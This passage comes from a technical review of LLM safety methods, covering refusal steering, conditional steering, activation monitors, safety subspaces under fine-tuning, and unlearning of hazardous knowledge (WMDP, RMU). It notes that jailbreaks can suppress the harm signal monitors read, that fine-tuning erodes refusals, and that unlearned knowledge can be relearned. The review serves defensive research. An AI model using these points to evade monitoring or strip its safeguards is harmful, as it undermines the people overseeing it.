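The edited vectors kept 88–113% of the original effect on the traits, and safety also improved on three types of attack absent from the training data. On XSTest, false refusals rose by at most about 3 points compared with the unsteered models. Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety is separable from the intended effect.

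The results support a practical version of that claim, but the search may have added some protection as well as removing the damage. Removing only the harmful part of a vector should bring attack success back to its original level. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell well below that level, whether the edited vector was added or subtracted. This could happen because projecting out a learned direction can add a component as well as remove one. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the learned direction is (0.6, −0.8), the result is (0.64, 0.48), which has a second component that v lacked.

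The limits on the search were also essential, because without them it finds directions that make the model refuse nearly everything. In one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points without the limit on false refusals and by 50 points without either limit.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Instead of cleaning up the vector, a developer can apply it to fewer inputs. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. The method has three steps:

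1. Compute a condition direction from prompts that should trigger the edit and prompts that should not.
2. While the model processes a new prompt, measure how similar its activation is to that direction.
3. Add the steering vector if the similarity passes a threshold, and otherwise leave the activation alone.

The steering vector can be as damaging as before, because it never touches inputs below the threshold. What has to be separable is the decision about when to steer. O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with a separate classifier as the detector and their refusal feature clamped at 12:

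| Measure (%) | No steering | Always steering | Steering when the classifier fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

Conditional steering kept 73% of the safety gain on Wild Guard and avoided about 95% of the increase in false refusals. The remaining unsafe prompts got through mainly because the classifier missed them. The test may also overstate how well the method works, since the classifier came from the creators of Wild Guard and is probably more accurate on that kind of prompt than it would be on real traffic. O'Brien and colleagues expect attacks that fool the classifier to defeat conditional steering too.

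In Siu and colleagues' tests, conditional steering towards compliance with harmful requests was as effective as unfiltered steering in all three models and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias. They suggest this is because questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the steering was applied too often. Using a detector limits how often a vector is applied, but doesn't reduce the damage it does when applied. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against made-up answers still caused severe side effects, including more compliance with harmful requests.

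For the Python question, the developer could reverse the condition and weaken refusal only when the request looks harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's activations at the end of a falsely refused request usually resemble those for harmless requests, which suggests that this could work. The jailbreak problem would remain because some attacks also make harmful requests look harmless. Maskey and colleagues' task-conditioned steering, a related approach, chooses the vector by task.

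### Using directions that benign inputs leave empty

A threshold makes an all-or-nothing decision. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces it with a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

x′ = x + λΔx

The edit Δx should be almost zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. The method first finds the null space of the benign activations, which consists of the directions in which they have no component. If P is the projection onto that space, then Px = 0 for every benign activation x in the sample. The method then fits a matrix M so that MPx is close to the refusal direction for malicious activations. Setting Δ = MP guarantees that the edit has no effect on the benign sample.

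For example, suppose benign activations always have the form (a, b, 0) and malicious ones the form (a, b, 2). P keeps only the third coordinate, and M turns a value of 2 into one full refusal vector. Benign prompts then get no steering, malicious prompts get the full vector, and a prompt with a third coordinate of 0.2 gets a tenth of it.

The constraint determines which inputs get steered, but it does not make the refusal direction less entangled. Once the third coordinate is large enough, the model receives an ordinary refusal vector with all its possible side effects. The method therefore needs harmful prompts to differ from benign ones along directions where benign prompts have no component. This is a stronger requirement than a classifier's, because a classifier can separate two groups even if both have components in every direction.

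With enough varied prompts, benign activations will probably vary at least slightly in every direction. The developer then has to treat directions with very little variation as empty, so the guarantee becomes approximate. Venkatesh and Kurapath's finding that activations vary substantially in only a few dimensions is encouraging, but it came from a small sample of prompts. If the benign sample lacks medical or security questions, directions that ordinary users need could also look empty.

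Sprejer and colleagues credit the method with preserving usefulness on benign prompts, as the algebra implies it should for prompts like those in the sample. But the algebra also implies that if a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations entirely into the space that benign prompts occupy, then Δx = 0 and the method adds no refusal. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that some jailbreaks move activations towards that space, although a two-dimensional plot can't show whether the activations still differ from benign ones in other dimensions. *AlphaSteer* criticises conditional steering for lacking a theoretical basis, but both methods depend on harmful prompts producing different activations from benign ones.

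### Reading a concept without changing it

The least invasive option is to read the activations without changing them, which leaves the model's abilities intact. A monitor computes a score such as rᵀx, and the developer decides how to handle high scores, for example by blocking the reply or sending it to a person for review. Latent Guard, the detector of Zhao and colleagues, works this way. Persona vectors can also serve as monitors, because a prompt's projection onto them helps predict whether the reply will show the corresponding trait.

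Reading a concept from a network requires less separation than editing it. In the earlier example of two models with identical predictions, linear probes recovered refusal and topic exactly in both, but ablating refusal worked without side effects in only one. A monitor only has to read the concept, so it doesn't matter whether other computations share its direction.

The concept still has to be distinguishable from everything correlated with it. If a harm direction also partly encodes chemistry, the monitor will raise more false alarms on harmless chemistry questions. Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. If the developer blocks every flagged request, most of the blocks will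 be new over-refusals.

Anthropic uses models' internal activity to monitor them in production. In Anthropic's *Interpretability Team Priorities Update*, Jack Lindsey writes that tools that translate this activity into text are becoming the basis of such monitors. The interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Attackers can also target the signal that a monitor reads. Some of the jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied suppressed the harm signal only in the prompt, so a monitor should read the response as well. Even then, the harmful ability is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the monitor.

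## Tests for a separate safety region in the weights

Many developers fine-tune a safety-trained model on data for their own task. This changes the weights and often weakens refusals, even when the data contain nothing harmful. If safety training altered the weights along only a few directions, a developer could protect those directions and let the rest change. Several defences rely on this idea, but two papers presented at the 2026 ICLR conference give conflicting evidence on whether it works.

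### Splitting and projecting a weight update

Each linear layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning replaces W with W + D. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the update D into simple parts:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Part i takes the input's component along the unit vector vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along the unit vector uᵢ. The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the uᵢ, and the parts are ordered from largest σᵢ to smallest. An update is low-rank if a few parts account for nearly all of it.

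A researcher can build a candidate safety subspace from the first k output directions, u₁, …, u_k, of the update made by safety training. The matrix P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_ku_kᵀ projects onto this subspace. A later fine-tuning update D splits into PD, which lies inside the subspace, and D − PD, which lies outside it.

Suppose safety training changed only the first of two output coordinates, and the rows of the later update are (2, 1) and (0, 3). Removing the safety part of the update deletes the first row. The update's energy, the sum of its squared entries, is 14, and the first row contributes 5, so the deletion removes about 36% of the energy. If the hypothesis is right, that 36% should account for most of the damage to safety and little of the new skill.

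Putting the projection on the other side of the update, as DP rather than PD, limits which inputs the update responds to instead of what it writes.

### Evidence for a small safety region

Some early evidence came from deleting weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that removing about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, made its safety collapse. Removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. Safety therefore depended on a small set of weights, but freezing them did not preserve it during fine-tuning.

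Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, make a stronger claim, that safety occupies a low-rank subspace isolated from general abilities. Their method repairs a model after fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the safe model on 500 harmful questions and answers, and reverse the resulting weight change to get a "safety vector".
2. Record each layer's outputs as the safe model processes 128 harmful requests with refusals, and use SVD to find the main output directions.
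3. Project the safety vector onto those directions and add the result to the model that needs repair.

After fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. The repair raised the refusal rate to 99%, while the model's score for similarity to reference answers fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. Adding the whole safety vector, as an earlier method does, cut that score to 0.18.

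The claim of isolation rests on a second experiment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks, which badly hurt two of its benchmark scores. They then added only the projected part of that update to the original model:

| Model | AdvBench refusals | GSM8K | BBH (reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 82.8 | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned for safety | 98% | 81.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
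| Original plus projected update | 98% | 84.5 | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The projected update kept the whole safety gain and none of the damage, so the damage was avoidable. It's less clear that the choice of subspace prevented it. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with DARE, which drops random entries of the update and scales up the rest, but not with a random subspace of the same rank or a scaled-down update. The damage may also have been shallow, since MMLU scores did not change and the fall on BBH may reflect answers in the wrong format more than lost reasoning.

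GuardSpace, the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, acts during fine-tuning. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes W and trains only an added product of two thin matrices, BA. Zhang and colleagues run harmful prompts through the model and collect the inputs X to each layer. They then find the projection P onto the directions that those inputs leave empty, so that PX = 0, and train BAP in place of BA. Whatever values B and A take, the layer's output on those prompts stays the same:

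(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

This is the counterpart of AlphaSteer, which uses the directions in which benign inputs have little or no component. The guarantee is probably approximate here too, because the 520 prompts that Zhang and colleagues use would give 7,800 input vectors at 15 tokens each. That is enough to span all 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer in Llama-2-7B, unless very small components count as zero.

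GuardSpace also decides which weights to train. It ranks the parts of W by their importance on harmful prompts, freezes the important ones and starts the adapter from the 128 least important. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately on Llama-2-7B, using mathematics problems from GSM8K with 10% harmful examples mixed in:

| Training method | Harmful replies | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
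| None | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Freezing the safety-relevant weights only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Freezing the supposed safety region hardly helped. Nearly all the protection came from the projection, which stops the update from responding to inputs like those of harmful prompts but doesn't pick out a region of the weights. With a projector built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were harmful, compared with 4–6% when it was built from more than about 220.

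### Directions that amplify everything

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis directly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They took one kind of subspace from the difference in weights between each developer's aligned chat model and its base model. That difference includes much besides safety, so they took another kind from base models they had fine-tuned only on safe replies.

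In their first experiment, they trained each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful exchanges. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along the top directions of the alignment update. As controls, they used random directions from the alignment update and directions from a random matrix. All three sets of directions captured the same share of an update's energy, whether the update came from the mathematics problems or the harmful exchanges.

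The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results of keeping half the directions. The harm score is a judge model's average rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to AdvBench prompts.

| Model | GSM8K (%), before and after full update | Top half | Random half | Harm score, before and after full update | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
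| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 76 | 74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 25 | 23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 → 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

On average, the random half kept about a third of both the accuracy gain and the increase in harm, while the top half kept 47% of the accuracy gain and 54% of the increase in harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply ones along which any update has a large effect. The figures mostly support this conclusion, but in Llama-2 7B the top half was somewhat selective for harm. It kept 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21% for the random half, and 60% of the accuracy gain, compared with 50%.

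The second experiment tested whether a developer could exploit such a difference. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the top alignment directions, the supposed safety subspace, from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did GSM8K accuracy. Removing these directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random ones, but it lowered accuracy more.

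In the paper's tables for this mixture, scores rise with the number of directions, so the tables appear to show the reverse operation, keeping the top directions. These results also show no consistent selectivity. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top half of the directions had a higher harm score than a random half (1.60 vs. 1.46) but no higher accuracy. In Llama-3.2 1B, the top half had higher accuracy (25% vs. 22%) and about the same harm score.

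The result held when Ponkshe and colleagues trained one model for safety with a different algorithm, and when they projected single layers of another model. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores barely changed and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts stayed at 3–6%, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the pattern.

The subspaces from safety-only training are a weaker test than they seem because that training lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's own alignment lowered it to 1.74. The safety-tuned model also solved only 2.4% of GSM8K problems, so it had little math ability to separate from safety.

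### What subspace overlap can miss

The other two experiments looked for any shared safety region, wherever it might lie. Ponkshe and colleagues took the main directions of two updates, enough to cover a chosen share of each one's energy, and measured how far the two sets overlap:

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the two sets) / (size of the smaller set)

The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own region, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap more than any other pair, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The safety-only update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

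This measure would miss a small safety region. If two updates each have 100 main directions and share only one, the score is 0.01, even if that direction controls refusal. The useful and harmful updates also came from short training runs with the same settings on the same starting model, which could make them alike for reasons unrelated to safety.

In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the measure to activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful content. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics set. The researchers take this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace.

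A linear probe can still separate two groups whose subspaces overlap. Suppose harmful activations have the form (1, t) and harmless ones (−1, t), with t varying between −5 and 5 in both. The two groups have the same main directions, so their overlap is 1, but the first coordinate separates them perfectly. Difference-in-means finds that coordinate, so the harm and refusal directions in earlier sections are compatible with this result. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along such directions works in a given model, but they deny that the directions form a stable region that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning.

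### Why GuardSpace succeeds where removal fails

With 20% harmful examples in the training data, GuardSpace kept Llama-2-7B's harmful replies to 2.4%, against 60% for LoRA, with nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K (24.4% vs. 24.6%). Ponkshe and colleagues used a similar mixture on the same model family and found no selective way to remove the harm. The studies use the word "subspace" for different things:

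| Study | Source of the subspace | Use of the subspace | Main measure of utility | Random-subspace control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Weight change from alignment or safety training | Keep or remove part of a finished update | GSM8K accuracy gained in fine-tuning | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Layer outputs on harmful requests | Add back part of a safety vector | Task scores and general benchmarks | None reported |
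| Zhang and colleagues | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Constrain the update throughout training | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task | None reported |

The results probably conflict partly because the methods remove directions at different times. Deleting directions from a finished update breaks whatever the model learned to do with them. If those directions are unavailable from the start of training, the model can learn the same task using others, as it evidently did in GuardSpace.

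It also matters that the projector acts on the adapter's inputs. If a harmful training example produces inputs that the projector removes, the adapter has no effect on them and learns nothing from them. GuardSpace therefore works partly as a filter on the training data, which would explain why the rate of harmful replies hardly rose as the share of harmful examples grew. This filtering depends on harmful and useful requests producing different inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on film reviews, news topics and school mathematics, all far from the subjects of most harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on chemistry or computer security would be a harder test, because the useful examples would share more of their inputs with harmful ones.

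The negative result is fairly narrow. It covers linear subspaces taken from the largest parts of a weight update, and Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study nonlinear structure. It also does not apply to models trained to keep a kind of knowledge in chosen weights, as gradient masking does. But it does count against defences that define a safety subspace in this way. For example, *LoX* (2025) defines it by the top directions of the alignment update, then strengthens those directions to make safety more durable. That could work even if those directions strongly affect every kind of behaviour, so its success would not show that they hold only safety.

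More recent methods make weaker assumptions. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the parts of an update that lie outside its estimated safety subspace instead of deleting them. *ASCENT* (2026) observes that the safety subspace also contains useful parts of the task update. It estimates whether the update helps or harms safety along each direction and suppresses only the harmful movements, whereas an ordinary projection would discard the helpful ones too.

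### Updates that drift towards safety directions

*ASCENT* guarantees only that the immediate, first-order effect of an update does not make safety worse. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such guarantees fail as training continues. It starts from the puzzle that harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, even though in a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to a small set of safety directions.

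Their explanation is that the path of training bends. After a short training time t, the weights θ have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + …

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If g is perpendicular to the safety directions, the first term does no damage, but Hg can still point along them.

For example, suppose weight a matters for the task, weight b matters for safety, and both start at 0. If the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, gradient descent moves a at the rate 1 + b and b at the rate a. Only a moves at first, but b starts to move as a grows. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is ½b², it is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

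Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power growth for early training under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few sharply sensitive directions, the first gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature must bend the training path towards them. The third condition means they assume the bending that causes the damage, yet they call the damage inevitable. They did not test this condition in a real model because doing so requires too much computation.

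The theorem also describes training without constraints. In the example, a developer who cancels the movement of b at every step keeps b at 0 throughout training. Springer and colleagues reply that the sensitive directions turn as the weights change, so a fixed projector no longer matches them. This may happen, but GuardSpace's fixed projector kept the success rate of harmful requests near its minimum for all eight epochs (passes through the data) that Zhang and colleagues tested. Without the projector, the rate rose above 20% after six or seven epochs.

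Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory but did not measure how fast the damage grows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. They also computed how much each finished update overlapped with those directions. The overlap distinguished most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. Not every run caused damage. With LoRA, Llama's harm score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on mathematics or dialogue summaries.

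*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the damage to curvature, but locates it more precisely, in the late MLP layers that turn the model's internal representation of safety into a refusal. According to the paper, benign fine-tuning disrupts these layers but leaves the representation in place. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions still recognised them as harmful. If this account is right, a defence should protect the link between recognising harm and refusing, which may not lie along the largest directions of the alignment update.

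### Safety scores of a less able model

All these comparisons depend on safety scores, and fine-tuning can change those scores by changing what a model can say. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. They measured task accuracy and the coherence of the replies alongside safety, using 1,840 harmful prompts.

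Two of the datasets call for single-letter or one-word answers. Some models trained on them answered harmful requests the same way, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B trained on ARC's science questions had a harmfulness rate of 49%, up from 27% before training. Much of that increase probably reflects lost fluency. The opposite error is also possible, because a judge that looks for dangerous content might call a model safe when it answers "B" to a request for bomb instructions, since that reply gives no help.

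This problem may affect the studies above by Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Both include classification tasks with very short answers, and Zhou and colleagues score safety with Llama Guard 3. Some of the damage they report in unprotected models may therefore be incoherence, and some of the repair may be a return to normal sentences. The problem is less likely to affect their results on mathematics and medical questions.

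Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a defence that takes its subspace from the difference between aligned and base weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues do. It projects an update onto that subspace when the two differ too much. The table compares the most accurate version of each model under LoRA and under SafeLoRA:

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA → SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, LoRA → SafeLoRA |
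|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

If the subspace held only safety, SafeLoRA should have improved safety in every row. If safety and learning traded off at a fixed rate, no row should show both improving or both getting worse. Some of these differences may not be real, because the choice of test prompts can reverse a comparison. For example, after training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

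## Removing hazardous knowledge, after training and during it

Epifantsev and colleagues found that a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can still have its hazardous knowledge. A developer who expects attackers to get past refusals may therefore want to remove the knowledge itself. This is harder than removing refusals, because hazardous virology consists largely of ordinary biology.

### Why knowledge is harder to separate than refusal

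Virology, unlike refusal, consists of thousands of facts, each connected to other parts of biology. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish such facts from capabilities, which arise when a model combines facts from several fields. They argue that harmless facts can add up to a dangerous capability. For example, a model that has unlearned a particular software exploit may work it out again from basic programming knowledge. Removing that knowledge too would prevent this, but it would make the model useless to programmers.

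The same fact can also be dangerous or useful depending on who asks. The details of a software vulnerability can help an attacker break into a system or a defender repair it. Removing such knowledge can even make a model less safe, because it may then fail to recognise and avoid that type of vulnerability.

Barez and colleagues present these as open problems and do not measure how often models rebuild removed knowledge. How often they do so probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that reasons well can rederive what follows from general principles, but it can't easily rederive a laboratory protocol that people found by trial and error.

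A strict definition of unlearning makes the conflict sharper. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for methods that match retraining. If D is the training data and F the forget set, the requirement is

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

If F taught the model a general ability that the rest of the data does not teach, the retrained model lacks that ability, so the unlearned model must lose it too. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions but still reasons better because of them, it has not unlearned them.

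Exactly unlearning papers on altering viruses, so that the model matches one retrained without them, guarantees neither safety nor usefulness. The hazard remains if other papers in the training data teach it, and the model loses any methods those papers taught it that vaccine researchers need. Most safety work has the looser aim of making a model fail at hazardous tasks, which Yoon and colleagues call capability suppression.

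### WMDP and RMU

The standard test of that aim is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the question set that Epifantsev and colleagues used. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Publishing questions about actual weapons would be dangerous, so the benchmark asks about knowledge one step away, such as how to reconstruct viruses from genetic material. The hope is that a model without this knowledge can't reach the more dangerous kind. To check this, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

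The paper also introduced an unlearning method, now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It works as follows:

1. Collect a forget set, such as biology papers related to the questions, and a retain set of Wikipedia text.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the model and choose one layer.
3. Train the model so that its activations at that layer move towards a random vector on forget text.
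4. At the same time, penalise any change in its activations on retain text.
5. Update only the weights of that layer and the two before it.

The loss combines steps 3 and 4:

loss = mean of ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · mean of ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

In this formula, h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy, u is the random direction, and c sets its length. The weight α sets how strongly the method preserves the original activations on retained text. After training, a question about hazardous virology produces an activation with little information that the later layers can use.

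In the first version of the method, called CUT, the target was not random. It was the original activation plus a multiple of the difference between prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". This version gave the following results, where guessing would score 25% on the first three tests:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
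| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.33 → 7.20 | 7.65 → 7.11 |

Zephyr's average MMLU score changed little, but the model did much worse in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. Its scores on college biology and computer science stayed about the same, while its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, even though MMLU tests these at an introductory level. They are two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so even a fall to chance in both would lower the average by only a point or two.

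The choice of retain data is further evidence of entanglement. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computer science text to protect those neighbouring subjects, but unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on closely related material tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

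RMU also probably doesn't erase much. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis that attributes much of its effect to noise that the edited layers inject when they detect hazardous text. If so, the knowledge would remain in the other layers. This fits a common finding that a little fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge, sometimes even when the fine-tuning text is harmless and unrelated.

### Damage near the forget set

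Later work searched for damage that average scores miss. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. Some of its test questions cover topics close to the forget set. Others, on more distant topics, come from a model trained by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model fails. This search shows that holes exist, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites this work as evidence that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA can miss collateral damage.

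*DUET* (2026), which trains a model to imitate another model's refusals, reports that examples near the border between forget and retain data unlearn poorly. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tries to push the activations for the two kinds of data apart during unlearning. In one test this cut a measure of entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1, and the overall score improved in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. The extra training term may also help in other ways, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced entanglement.

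Other methods restrict weight changes to directions that the model hardly uses when processing retained text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does this with Wikipedia as the retained text, but still reports a clear trade-off on WMDP between removing hazards and preserving general ability. Wikipedia may be too different from the hazardous material. *ConceptGuard* (2026) provides closer comparisons by pairing harmful and benign uses of the same concept.

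Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses those pairs. The method runs 2,076 benign questions through the model and finds the main directions of the inputs to a layer. It then trains a weight update to raise the model's loss on hazardous cybersecurity text, with a projection that stops the update from responding to those directions. GuardSpace uses the same kind of projection to preserve a model's outputs on harmful prompts, whereas here it preserves outputs on benign ones. The update acts on the attention components in the last quarter of the layers. There, the directions that cover 95% of the benign inputs' energy take up only 8% of the dimensions, so lack of room is not the obstacle. The results were still mixed:

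| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 30.6% → 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 78.0% → 66.9% |

Qwen answered far fewer hazardous requests but lost almost none of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly steers models towards refusal. SmolLM3 almost never refused, before or after the edit. Granite lost the hazardous knowledge, but it also lost 20 points on MMLU. Ronchetti also tried other thresholds and a version without training, but MMLU scores fell whenever accuracy on hazardous questions fell substantially.

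The paper reports that benign ability survived almost perfectly, but it measures only the share of benign questions the model does not refuse. Granite still scored 99.8% on this measure after its MMLU score had collapsed. In Qwen, an ordinary LoRA update without the projection also left the score unchanged, so the score is not evidence that the projection protected anything. Ronchetti's relearning test is also weak evidence. Further training on hazardous text did not restore Qwen's lost accuracy, but the edit had removed only about one point.

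### Which facts remain after unlearning

Entanglement within the forgotten subject may also affect which facts a model can still recall. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on four models with questions about Harry Potter and US senators. They built a graph that links two names if they appear together in the source text, then scored each prompt by the names in it:

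score = Σ (times the name appears in the prompt) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central figure)

A prompt that names one central figure and one character two steps away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often. The correlation then changed in a way that depended on the unlearning method:

| Condition | Correlation between score and correct recall |
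|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After training the model to give generic answers | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After raising its loss on the forget set, with a KL penalty to protect other outputs | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that the first method hides answers but leaves the knowledge intact, while the second damages weights that many of the forgotten facts share, so it affects well-connected facts most. To test for a causal effect, they reworded prompts to name more or fewer people and things without changing the question. Rewording that raised the score increased recall from 11% to 69% after the first method, but reduced it from 13% to 4% after the second.

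A simpler possible explanation is that an extra name gives the model a clue but also makes the prompt look more like the forget set, which could trigger the suppression. The experiment cannot rule this out because the graph describes the source text, not the model's activations. The prompts in the rewording test also fit poorly with the reported correlation. Before any rewording, models treated with the second method recalled 37% of the facts asked for in high-scoring prompts but only 13% of those in low-scoring ones. High-scoring prompts were also more likely to produce fabricated answers after this method. Still, rewording changed recall enough that a developer should test an unlearned model with several wordings of each question.

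### Varying entanglement while the data stay fixed

These studies vary the prompts or the unlearning method but use existing models without changing their entanglement, so they do not show that entanglement inside a model causes the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained models with different degrees of entanglement and then unlearned the same subject from each.

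They used a form of gradient routing, a technique introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing masks the gradients so that chosen examples change only chosen weights. The variant here, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer as a biology subnetwork, and treats the training text in three ways:

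| Training text | Parts of the network that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Biology subnetwork only |
| A random 10% of other articles | All except the biology subnetwork | All except the biology subnetwork |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | All | All |

The first row keeps biology out of the shared weights, and the second teaches the rest of the network to work without the subnetwork.

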